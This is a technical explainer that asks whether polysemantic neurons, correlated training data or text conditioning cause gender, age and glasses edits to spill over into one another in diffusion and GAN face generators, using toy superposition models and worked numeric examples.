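# Do polysemantic neurons explain entangled sensitive attributes in image generators?

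## Neurons, features and attributes in image generators

Image generators are neural networks that turn random numbers into pictures, usually guided by a written prompt. Researchers can change a trait of a generated face, such as its apparent gender, its age or whether it wears glasses, by adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal state while it generates the picture. Other traits usually change too. For example, changing a face from female to male may also make it look older, and may add or remove glasses.

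Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, measured how much editing one trait changes others in a model of celebrity faces. In each of ten runs, they drew 100 random faces, applied an edit for gender and used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, to measure the change in five traits. On average the gender score moved by 0.66, the age score by 0.58, smiling by 0.40 and glasses by 0.28. These are absolute values, so they don't show whether glasses were added or removed. An edit for glasses looked even less precise, moving age by 0.68, gender by 0.66 and glasses by only 0.32. These comparisons are tentative because each trait has its own pair of text prompts, so the scores may not share a scale.

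Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, show similar entanglement in images. One editing method in their comparison made a face male but also added signs of old age. Another, meant to change gender, also changed the apparent race of some faces and removed details such as eyeglasses. These examples were selected by researchers with a rival method, but they fit the measurements.

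One possible explanation for why these traits change together is that single neurons in the generator each represent several unrelated concepts. Gender, age and glasses would then depend on some of the same neurons, so editing one would affect the others. To judge this explanation, we need to know roughly how a generator works, what counts as a neuron, and what people mean by entangled attributes.

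### From noise to a picture

Most of the evidence comes from diffusion models. In training, a developer takes a photograph x₀ and mixes it with random noise n:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · n

The number αₜ falls towards zero as the step t rises, so xₜ is almost entirely noise at late steps. The network receives xₜ and has to predict the noise, n. Generation runs in reverse, starting from pure noise. At each step, subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling what remains gives an estimate of the finished picture. The sampling procedure then adds back a slightly smaller amount of noise and passes the result to the network again. Repeating this many times produces a face. In one common variant, DDIM, no randomness enters after the start, so the same initial noise always gives the same image. Researchers can therefore run the process twice, change one thing inside the network on the second run,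 and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

Stable Diffusion and related models first use an autoencoder to compress the image into a smaller array of numbers, then add and remove noise in that array (*Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, 2026).

The network that predicts the noise has traditionally been a U-Net. Its first half shrinks the picture in stages while adding channels, which are separate maps of numbers that each respond to some pattern. Its second half expands the result back to full size. In the face model that Haas and colleagues edited, the input has 3 colour channels of 256 by 256 pixels, and the middle layer, called the bottleneck, has 512 channels of 8 by 8. Side connections carry finer detail past the bottleneck, so it does not determine the whole image. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two faces and kept the noise fixed, gender and other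 high-level traits were swapped too, but the backgrounds were not.

Kwon, Jeong and Uh found in 2022 that adding an offset at a diffusion model's bottleneck changes what the picture shows, and editing methods have continued to use the bottleneck since. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on their procedure. *FLUID* (2025), which replaces the identity of a face in a photograph, edits there partly because a diffusion model can reconstruct a real photograph more faithfully than the older generators described below.

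Many newer systems replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (Peebles and Xie, 2023). It cuts the noisy image into patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through a long stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention part, in which patches exchange information, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two parts in language models. The standard diffusion transformer keeps the same number of patches throughout, so it has no low-resolution middle, and findings about the U-Net bottleneck may not apply to it. Shi and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

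A network called a text encoder turns the words of a prompt into a list of vectors. In a U-Net, these vectors then influence the image through cross-attention. Each location in the image computes a query, each word vector supplies a key and a value, and the closer the match between query and key, the more of that word's value the location receives. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (2025) describes the role of cross-attention as assigning features to the right places. Some transformers instead put words and image patches into one sequence and apply attention across both. In both designs, a word such as "doctor" passes through two sets of learned weights before it affects any pixels. The face model of Haas and colleagues lacks this route because it takes no prompt.

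Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, are older and simpler to run. Training sets a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The trained generator turns a latent code, a list of random numbers (512 in the models discussed here), into an image in a single pass. Researchers edit the image by editing the code. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) found a flat boundary for each of five traits, such as one separating male from female codes, and then moved codes straight across it. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this GAN work.

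### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's activations. In a convolutional network such as the U-Net, a neuron is one channel, so the bottleneck above has 512 neurons, each with a response at 64 positions. In the feed-forward part of a transformer, a neuron is one hidden value. A direction is a pattern across many neurons, written as a list with one number per neuron. Adding a multiple of that list to the activations moves them along the direction, which is how the edits in the opening examples work.

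A feature is a property that the network represents. Researchers usually model it as a direction, which may not line up with any one neuron. Barez and colleagues set a stricter test, under which a feature's activation should predict the presence of its concept, and changing that activation should change the related behaviour. They also allow for features with curved shapes that no single direction captures.

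A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. It can be hard to tell whether concepts are unrelated. A neuron that responds to grey hair and wrinkles might simply track age. One that responds to glasses and male faces is harder to classify, because a network trained on thousands of images showing both may represent them as one pattern. Barez and colleagues also require a causal effect, so a neuron counts as polysemantic only if intervening on it affects behaviour tied to both concepts.

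Even when neurons are polysemantic, an edit can change one attribute without changing another if it uses the right combination of neurons. For example, in a layer with only two neurons, the gender direction might be (0.7, 0.7) and the age direction (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons contribute to both attributes, so turning up either neuron alone changes gender and age together. But the two directions are perpendicular, so adding the whole gender direction changes the age reading by 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0. Side effects are harder to avoid if the network stores more features than it has neurons (superposition), because the directions then cannot all be perpendicular.

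A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. Researchers hope that each entry represents one concept, so that an editor can change gender-related entries without changing those for age or glasses.

### Three meanings of "entangled"

In this literature, gender, age and race are labels that a classifier assigns to faces. Shi and colleagues, for example, used two classes for gender, three for age and four for race. The generated faces don't belong to real people, so the labels describe only appearance and can't be checked against a true answer. As an invented example, suppose a generator produces 100 faces and a classifier sorts them as follows.

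| | Glasses | No glasses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Female | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The right-hand column shows *output skew*, or unequal shares of groups among the generated images. Here 30 faces look male and 70 look female. *BiasMap* (2025) measures skew as the difference between two shares, which gives 0.40 and does not depend on who wears glasses.

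*Sample association* means that two attributes appear together more often than expected by chance. Half of the male faces have glasses, compared with a tenth of the female faces. If the attributes were independent, we would expect 30 × 22 / 100 = 6.6 male faces with glasses, but there are 15. The correlation coefficient for the table is about 0.44, which is realistic. Across 500,000 images from a GAN, Shen and colleagues measured correlations of 0.47 between gender and glasses, 0.42 between gender and age, and 0.35 between age and glasses. Pose and smiling had correlations close to zero with all other attributes.

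*Edit spillover* is a change in one attribute caused by an internal edit aimed at another. Suppose an editor reruns the 70 female faces from the same starting noise, adds the gender direction each time, and gets 70 faces that look male. Seven of the originals wore glasses. If the same seven are the only ones wearing glasses after the edit, there was no spillover, but if 35 of the new faces wear them, there was a lot. The table cannot show which will happen, because both outcomes are compatible with the same 100 original faces. *SC2GAN* (2023) uses a similar measure, plotting the average change in the other attributes against the change in the target. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) calls spillover attribute entanglement. It gives the example of an edit that is meant to make a face older but also adds glasses, and it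 attributes such links either to biology, as with race and skin colour, or to biased datasets, as with gender and smiling.

(*BiasMap* has yet another use for the word. It calls a demographic concept and, say, a profession entangled if their attention maps cover the same pixels. That is a measurement inside the model and does not fit any of the three meanings. It also needs careful reading for faces, where gender, age and glasses occupy much the same region in any case.)

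A theory that explains one of these need not explain the others. If a generator draws 50 male and 50 female faces but each group wears glasses at the same rate as before, 25 of the men and 5 of the women wear them. The skew is gone, but the association is as strong as it was. The generator could instead keep the split of 30 men to 70 women and give glasses to 6 of the men and 14 of the women. One in five would then wear them in both groups, which removes the association but leaves the skew unchanged. *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* accordingly treats balancing the output and preserving everything else in the picture as separate aims.

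Spillover also depends on how the editor found the direction. Haas and colleagues average the activations of images that have a trait, do the same for images that lack it, and subtract the second average from the first. In the invented table, 50% of male faces and 10% of female faces have glasses. If the two traits add up in the activations, subtracting the female average from the male average gives a "gender" direction that contains 0.4 of a full step from no glasses to glasses. This would happen even if every neuron in the layer were monosemantic.

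Their repair supports the same conclusion. They subtracted from the gender direction its components along the directions for the other traits. This left the network and its neurons unchanged, yet the shift in age fell from 0.58 to 0.08 and the shift in glasses from 0.28 to 0.01. The shift in gender itself also fell, from 0.66 to 0.39, and the repaired glasses direction changed hats more than the original had (0.36 against 0.14). Still, if an edit goes wrong along one direction and mostly right along another, its failure, taken alone, is poor evidence about what individual neurons do.

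Association and spillover should match in one setting, the mathematical model that Shen and colleagues use for GANs. In this model, latent codes come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and each trait score is proportional to the code's position along that trait's direction. If n₁ and n₂ are two such directions of unit length, the correlation between the traits across random images equals n₁ᵀn₂, which also determines how far a step along n₁ moves the second trait. Their measurements roughly fit this, since n₁ᵀn₂ is 0.52 for the gender and glasses directions and the correlation between those traits in the images is 0.47. Both figures come from the same images and classifier, though, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent measurements would give.

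Even in GANs, two attributes can change together when their directions barely overlap. StyleGAN, a later design, converts the latent code into a second code before generating the image. In that second space, Shen and colleagues found an age direction that also added glasses, although it was nearly perpendicular to the glasses direction. Subtracting the overlap had almost no effect because the overlap was so small.

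Three metrics recur in the experiments on removing bias:

- Fairness Discrepancy (FD) is the straight-line distance between the group shares in the generated images, as a classifier estimates them, and a target such as equal shares, so lower means more balanced.
- FID is a distance between the statistics of generated images and those of a reference set, both taken from a standard image-recognition network, and researchers read a lower value as better quality.
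- CLIP-I is the similarity between an image before and after an edit, measured with CLIP embeddings, so higher means that less has changed.

For the invented table, with a classifier that is certain of every label, FD for gender is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. It would be zero for the 50 to 50 sample in which men wear glasses five times as often as women, because FD measures skew, not association. CLIP-I comes closer to measuring spillover, but it lumps all changes together, including the intended one, and an edit that does nothing gets a perfect score. Shi and colleagues note this last problem and advise comparing CLIP-I only among methods that do reduce the bias.

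### The explanations to compare

Shi and colleagues blame polysemantic neurons for the side effects of editing. They argue that the same neurons serve several attributes, so an edit to the whole internal state also changes attributes it wasn't meant to change. A second possible explanation is the training data. *Disentangled Face Attribute Editing via Instance-Aware Latent Space Search* (2021) notes that older people tend to wear glasses in FFHQ, a widely used collection of face photographs, and so predicts that age and glasses will be entangled in a GAN trained on it. On this view, the generator has learned a real correlation in its data and would reproduce it regardless of how its neurons represented the attributes. The third possible explanation is text conditioning, in which the entanglement comes from associations in the text encoder or in the attention layers that link the prompt to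 the image.

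## The case that shared neurons tie attributes together

The shared-neuron explanation is an argument in four steps:

1. An image generator represents more features than it has neurons.
2. Many of its neurons therefore respond to several unrelated concepts.
3. Gender, age and race share neurons with one another and with traits such as glasses or pose.
4. Anything that changes a shared neuron's activity, whether an edit or the generator's own computation, changes every attribute that depends on it.

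If all of this is true, shared neurons are enough to cause entanglement. A generator that takes no prompt and was trained on photographs in which men and women wore glasses equally often could still add glasses when someone edits a face to look male. This would also explain side effects that have no obvious connection to the edited trait, because they would depend on which concepts share neurons.

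In their work on the DiffLens method, Shi and colleagues start from the premise that "each neuron often corresponds to multiple, unrelated concepts", citing earlier research that includes the toy networks described below. Their claim is about edit spillover, and is weaker than the claim that polysemantic neurons cause output skew. On skew, they say that biases may come from the training data and that the trained model can amplify them. They also hypothesise that neurons collectively drive biased images, but this would not show that polysemanticity is the cause, because everything a network produces depends on its neurons.

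Shared neurons would not explain skew without a further assumption. Suppose a generator makes most faces smile, and its direction for smiling overlaps with its direction for female faces. Each smile would then push the face towards looking female, but the theory doesn't explain why the overlap should favour women over men.

### More features than neurons

A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 perpendicular directions, but photographs contain far more than 512 kinds of thing a network might represent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how a network can get around this limit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so they knew exactly what the features were. Each example is a list x of n feature values. Each feature is zero with probability S (its sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the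 n features into m hidden values, which represent neurons, and is trained to recover the original list. Because m is smaller than n, the network can't simply copy the list.

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction for one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each direction. The model then adds b, a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance that the researchers chose.

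With five features and two hidden values, the network kept more features as sparsity increased. When every feature was always present, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

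Elhage and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Dropping a feature means getting it wrong whenever it appears. Keeping it along a direction that overlaps with others causes *interference*: when one feature is active, the readings for the others move too. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where wᵢ is the direction for feature i and Iᵢ is its importance. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. In this version it never pays to keep more features than there are hidden values. The ReLU changes that. If only one feature is active and it overlaps negatively with another, the other's reading falls below zero and the ReLU removes the error. Such overlaps then do harm only when several features are active at once, which is rare if they are all sparse.

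It is less certain whether large networks do the same. Elhage and colleagues themselves write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in 2026 Barez and colleagues still listed superposition among the field's hypotheses.

If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, which need not be related. Researchers have found such neurons in image classifiers. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50, one that responded to lipstick and wild boars and another that responded to hedge mazes and toy terriers. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats a 2017 example of a neuron that responded to animal faces and car bodies. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated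 Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored channels in ResNet-50 and found more polysemanticity in a later layer than in an earlier one. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers rather than image generators.

### Polysemantic neurons without crowding

Polysemantic neurons can also arise in a layer that has room for all its features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* explains the lipstick neuron in terms of coordinates. A layer might hold no more features than neurons, all in perpendicular directions, but those directions might run between the neurons' axes instead of along them. According to Elhage and colleagues, some layers apply a function such as ReLU to each coordinate separately, which favors features that line up with single neurons. These layers include convolutional channels and the hidden values of a transformer's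 feed-forward part. In layers without such a function, the features could rotate to any angle and the next layer's weights could rotate to match, so a coordinate that represented exactly one concept would be a coincidence.

Chance at the start of training may also produce polysemantic neurons. A network begins with random weights, so two features may happen to have their strongest link to the same neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed that training can then strengthen both links, even when the network has enough neurons for every feature. They attribute this to causes including regularisation, which penalises large or widespread activity, and noise in the neurons. Such accidents could be common. If 100 features each settle on one of 512 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 512 chance of sharing a neuron, so we would expect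 about ten shared pairs even with about five neurons per feature. The paper presents this as a cause in addition to superposition, and both could occur in the same network.

Training settings also affect whether features share neurons. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features from 64 inputs. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss, but some had mostly monosemantic neurons and others mostly polysemantic ones, so sharing neurons did not improve their performance. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and another five had two. When the neurons' offsets started at negative values, networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested.

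The training data may also determine which concepts share a unit. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a unit in a sparse autoencoder comes to represent two concepts when they often appear together, even if they are uncorrelated. For example, two independent traits that each appear in 90% of images appear together in 81% of them. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out a similar case in neuroscience, where the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

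If a neuron responds to both men and glasses because many training photographs show the two together, then the data caused the link and the neuron is only how the network stores it. That makes it harder to treat shared neurons as a rival explanation to training data.

### Two worked examples

In the two-neuron layer from earlier, feature A lies along (0.71, 0.71) and feature B along (0.71, −0.71). A could represent "male" and B "glasses". Suppose only A is active, at a strength of 1. To read a feature, we multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, then add the products.

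| Edit | Activations | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0 |
| Double neuron 1 | (1.41, 0.71) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Double neuron 2 | (0.71, 1.41) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Double along A's direction | (1.41, 1.41) | 2 | 0 |

Doubling neuron 1 makes the face more male and moves it halfway to having glasses. Doubling neuron 2 has the opposite effect on glasses. An edit along A's direction doubles both neurons, so their effects on glasses cancel.

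*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the DiffLens team) uses this arrangement to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees puts each feature back on its own neuron with no loss of information, so the paper doesn't count the arrangement as superposition.

If a layer with two neurons also has to represent a third feature, C, the three directions can't all be perpendicular. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, for instance A along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these overlap by −0.5.

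| Active features, each at 1 | Readings of A, B, C | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When A is the only active feature, the readouts for B and C are each −0.5 times A's strength, and the ReLU sets them to zero. Two neurons then represent three features without error. When A and B are both active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel out and the layer has the same activations as when none is active, so later layers can't distinguish the two cases.

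Even editing along the right direction now has side effects. If B is active and we add one unit of A, the reading of B falls from 1 to 0.5. The ReLU doesn't correct this, because 0.5 is positive. The side effects are worse when an edit overshoots. If only A is active and we subtract two units of it to push the image past neutral, B and C both rise to 0.5, so the image gains two unrequested traits.

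Choosing a different direction can't fix the edit either, because every direction that changes A also changes B or C. For example, moving along (0.87, 0.5) leaves B alone, but C now falls by as much as A rises, which is twice the side effect it had before. Haas and colleagues repaired a glasses direction so that it changed age and gender less, but it then changed hats more. That result would fit this pattern, although it could have other causes.

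Neurons are polysemantic in both examples, but the features interfere in only one. The overlap between two feature directions is the sum, over all neurons, of the product of each neuron's weights for the two features. A product is nonzero only if that neuron responds to both features, so features that interfere always share at least one neuron. But the products can cancel, as they do in the rotated pair, so two features can share every neuron in a layer without interfering.

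This weakens Shi and colleagues' argument about edits to the whole internal state. Such an edit adds a direction across all the neurons, as in the last row of the first table. Polysemantic neurons alone would not make it go wrong. Either the features must also interfere, or the editor must have the wrong direction, which can happen for reasons unrelated to neurons.

We can also ask how much interference crowding forces on a layer. With d features in m neurons, and all directions of equal length, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower limit on the largest overlap:

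√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For three features in two neurons, this overlap is 0.5, as in the example. For 5,120 features in a layer of 512 neurons, it is only about 0.04, which is also about how much randomly chosen directions would typically overlap. If a generator spread its features evenly, changing gender would slightly disturb thousands of other features. The edit by Haas and colleagues instead moved age almost as much as gender. Large side effects like this are still possible, because trained networks need not spread their features evenly. Elhage and colleagues often found small groups of features that overlapped strongly with one another and not at all with the rest. To explain the edit this way, we would need some reason for gender and age to be in the same group.

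### Would gender and age share neurons?

The toy models suggest that gender and age are unlikely to be in superposition in a face generator. Almost every face has an apparent gender and age, so these features are not sparse. They are also important because they affect much of the picture, and Elhage and colleagues found that important features were the last to lose their own directions as sparsity rose.

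When two features sit at opposite ends of one neuron, so that its activation is A − B, the network's readings of them are wrong only if both are present. If each appears independently in 5% of images, both appear in 0.25% of them, so the network can store an extra feature with few errors. If each appears in half of all images, both appear in a quarter of them. The readings are then no better than always guessing the average, by the measure that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* uses.

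Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy network that squares its inputs. They measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

This is 1 for each feature in the rotated pair above and 2/3 for each feature in the triangle. In their network, the most important features get a value of 1, the least important get 0, and only those in between share dimensions. Features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. A trait that splits faces 30 to 70 has a kurtosis of about 1.8, while one found in 5% of faces has a kurtosis of about 18. The derivation assumes that all features have the same distribution, so we can't apply it directly to a mixture, but it suggests that hats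 would share dimensions before gender did.

This objection has limits. In a generator trained on pictures of all kinds, gender matters only when there is a person in the image, so it is sparser than in a model of faces. Even in a face model, race may be more likely than gender to share neurons, because a group that makes up a small part of the training set is a rare feature and contributes little to the loss. The toy models also assume independent features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that traits which often appear together may need separate directions, but may instead end up along overlapping ones, because each then helps the network reconstruct the other. That would tie gender to age quite strongly, though the underlying cause would again be the correlation in the data.

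The shared-neuron account offers one explanation for associations in ordinary samples, where nobody has edited anything. Scherlis and colleagues split the loss of their toy network into an error in representing real correlations and a penalty for "hallucinated correlations", which are absent from the data but appear in the output because the network's features overlap. Training leaves in some hallucinated correlations if this lets the network represent the real ones better. By analogy, a generator might link two traits that are not correlated in its training photographs. The analogy is loose, however, because the toy network's correlations are between its single output and pairs of input features, not between two visible traits.

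### What the explanation predicts

If shared neurons are what ties attributes together, we should expect the following:

- Neurons in the layers that people edit respond both to sensitive attributes and to unrelated traits, and changing one of these neurons changes both.
- Editing single neurons causes more spillover than editing along a well-chosen direction. If the features also interfere, some spillover remains even with the right direction.
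- Some traits change together although they are uncorrelated in the training data, and some side effects run against the data, such as glasses appearing when a face becomes female in a model trained on photographs where men wear them more often.
- Training the same generator again from different random weights changes which traits move together, at least where chance decided which features would share neurons.
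- Making a layer wider reduces spillover even if the training data stays the same. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made their toy networks more monosemantic.
- Balancing the training data leaves much of the spillover in place.
- Generators that take no prompt show as much spillover as those that do.

Finding polysemantic neurons would only weakly support this explanation, because the rotated pair also has them and a correct edit still causes no spillover. Retraining the generator from different random weights would be a better test, since a generator that had only learned the correlations in its training photographs should link roughly the same traits each time.

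## The case that correlated training data ties them together

On the training-data explanation, a generator links traits because its training photographs do, whatever its neurons look like.

The argument is simplest for a perfect fit. If the generator produces every image x with the same probability as the training data, p_gen(x) = p_data(x), then anything we can compute from the image must also have the same distribution. A classifier's labels depend only on the image, so

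P_gen(male, glasses) = P_data(male, glasses)

and likewise for every other combination. The generator then has exactly the output skew and sample association of its data. A program that stored the training photographs and returned one at random would have them too, and it has no neurons at all.

Real generators don't fit their training data perfectly, but some come close. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, to train generators that take no prompt. They compared each attribute's share in 10,000 generated images with its share in photographs kept out of training, using the same classifier to label both. For a group of attributes that includes "male" and "eyeglasses", a large diffusion model was off by an average of 0.71 percentage points. For a group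 that includes "young" and "smiling", the gap was at least 3.25 points. They link the larger gap to the classifier, because many faces lie close to its boundary between young and not young, and a small change in the images moves many of them across it. Since they measured attributes one at a time, we don't know whether the model also paired them correctly. For example, it could generate the right number of men and the right number of people with glasses, but the wrong number of men with glasses.

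Some evidence comes from *SC²GAN* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which computed correlations between attributes in FFHQ and in 500,000 images from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ. Age and glasses were correlated in both. The labels for the two sets of images came from different sources, so we can compare the pattern of correlations but not their exact sizes.

All this concerns ordinary samples. Edit spillover needs a further argument.

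### Spillover with perfectly separate neurons

Suppose a layer has one neuron for gender (0 for female, 1 for male) and another for glasses (0 for none, 1 for glasses). Both neurons are monosemantic and the two directions are perpendicular. In the images, 60% of male faces wear glasses, compared with 20% of female faces. Like Haas and colleagues, an editor subtracts the average activations of female faces from those of male faces:

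(1, 0.6) − (0, 0.2) = (1, 0.4)

Adding the vector (1, 0.4) to a female face without glasses, at (0, 0), moves it all the way to male and 40% of the way to glasses. If the generator draws glasses whenever the second neuron reaches 0.5, an edit 1.25 times as strong adds glasses to every face that lacked them.

The glasses direction has the same fault. If half the faces are male, then 75% of the faces with glasses are male, but only 33% of those without. The difference between the two groups' averages is about (0.42, 1), so adding glasses also makes a face more male.

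We might try to repair the gender direction as Haas and colleagues did, by subtracting its component along the glasses direction. Here that leaves about (0.71, −0.30). The change in gender is weaker, and the edit now removes glasses, because the direction used for the repair was biased too. (Haas and colleagues had better luck, since their repaired gender edit hardly changed glasses.)

Balancing the comparison works better. If the editor averages only faces without glasses, the difference is (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0), which is the correct direction. Any sample in which men and women wear glasses equally often gives the same result. The editor can therefore test, without changing the generator, whether finding the direction again from a balanced sample removes the spillover.

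### Rare combinations in StyleGAN2

Chen and colleagues noticed that most of the older faces StyleGAN2 generates wear glasses. Latent codes for old faces without glasses, or young faces with them, are rare. A boundary learned from typical codes to separate old faces from young ones is therefore likely to resemble the boundary between faces with and without glasses. Moving a young face towards "old" then tends to add glasses.

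Their method creates the missing combinations. StyleGAN2 sends a copy of its second code to each of 18 places in the generator. The procedure is as follows:

1. Learn a direction for an attribute such as age from ordinary codes, using either the boundary method of Shen and colleagues or one based on a classifier's gradients.
2. Apply it to only some of the 18 copies. This keeps the change more local and can produce a rare combination, such as an old face without glasses.
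3. Search for a single code that produces nearly the same image when all 18 places receive it.
4. Add the codes found in this way to the original ones, and learn the direction again from the combined set.

The generator's weights stayed the same throughout. Chen and colleagues moved faces along each direction in nine steps and measured the spillover. The new directions caused less spillover for every attribute they tested, with both methods of finding directions. They report the results only as curves, so it is hard to say how much less. In example images, adding more of the new codes also made glasses less likely to appear as a face aged.

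They also tried a simpler approach, choosing a balanced sample from the 500,000 existing images. This removed some of the entanglement, but editing along the new direction made faces unnaturally dark. They explain that there were too few images of rare combinations, and that the generator had not learned to draw them well. Balancing the comparison is therefore harder than in the two-neuron example, where every combination was available and equally well drawn.

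These results count against the idea that shared neurons make large spillover unavoidable, because the same neurons produced less spillover once the direction changed. They don't show that the neurons are monosemantic, since a correct direction can edit one trait alone even when neurons are polysemantic, as with the rotated pair in the previous section. Chen and colleagues also didn't train a second generator on photographs without the correlation, so they infer the role of the training data from the matching patterns and the success of the repair.

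### Independent codes and correlated traits

Researchers have also asked whether training could give a generator a disentangled code, which has one input number per trait, so that changing one number changes only one trait. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that training on images alone can't guarantee this.

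The theorem is easy to see with two independent Gaussian inputs, z₁ and z₂. Suppose z₁ controls gender and z₂ controls glasses. Now define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Like z₁ and z₂, u and v are independent Gaussians with the same distribution. A second generator could convert u and v back to z₁ and z₂, then do what the first one does. It would produce the same images with the same probabilities, but changing u would change both gender and glasses. Training on images alone gives no basis for choosing between the two generators. More generally, the theorem shows that any set of independent inputs with a density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new input affects every old one and the distribution stays the same.

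Locatello and colleagues point out that disentanglement may still be possible in practice, because a network's design or the structure of its data may favour the unmixed version. But when they trained over 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of images, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

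The theorem is sometimes a poor fit for the training-data explanation, because it holds even when the traits are independent. If anything, it shows that traits can be entangled without being correlated. It also doesn't rule out good edits, because an editor who uses labelled faces to find a direction has information that the theorem excludes.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that a generator with independent inputs can fit data with correlated traits perfectly only if its inputs are entangled, assuming a smooth one-to-one match between inputs and traits. The glasses example shows why, although the proof concerns continuous traits. With separate, independent inputs for gender (50% male) and glasses (40% of faces), the generator would draw men with glasses 20% of the time, but they make up 30% of the data. To match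 that, at least one input has to affect both traits. Fitting correlated data therefore favors entanglement, which goes further than Locatello and colleagues' finding that training may do nothing to prevent it.

The experiments support the proof, but more strongly in some settings than in others. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, which compress images into short random codes and reconstruct them, on simple artificial images. They varied how strongly pairs of properties were correlated, then scored how hard it was to separate each pair in the code. For object size and viewing angle in one set of images, the average score rose from 0.08 with no correlation to 0.38 with the strongest. In two other sets, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.17 and from 0.16 to 0.20.

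Much of this entanglement was easy to undo. A linear correction to two of the code's numbers, using labels for only 100 images, cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. One strongly entangled model could also reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training, so it had evidently learned enough about each property to handle them separately, even though its code mixed them. When Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single property, the models were often perfectly disentangled, despite the correlation in the data.

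*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) provides similar evidence. It trains a network so that parts of different codes can be recombined into valid images, which doesn't require the parts to be independent. With one to three correlated pairs of properties, a standard disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80. It is unclear how demanding this test was. The text describes a correlation of 0.1, which would be weak, but the results list σ = 0.1, which would be a very strong correlation on the scale Träuble and colleagues use.

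*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) argues that even with full labels, no code can store correlated traits in statistically independent parts. If one part records gender and another records glasses, the two parts have to be correlated because the traits are. The paper therefore requires independence only once the value of a trait is fixed. The two-neuron layer above passes this weaker test of separation because, although its neurons are correlated across all faces, the gender neuron carries no information about glasses among men alone.

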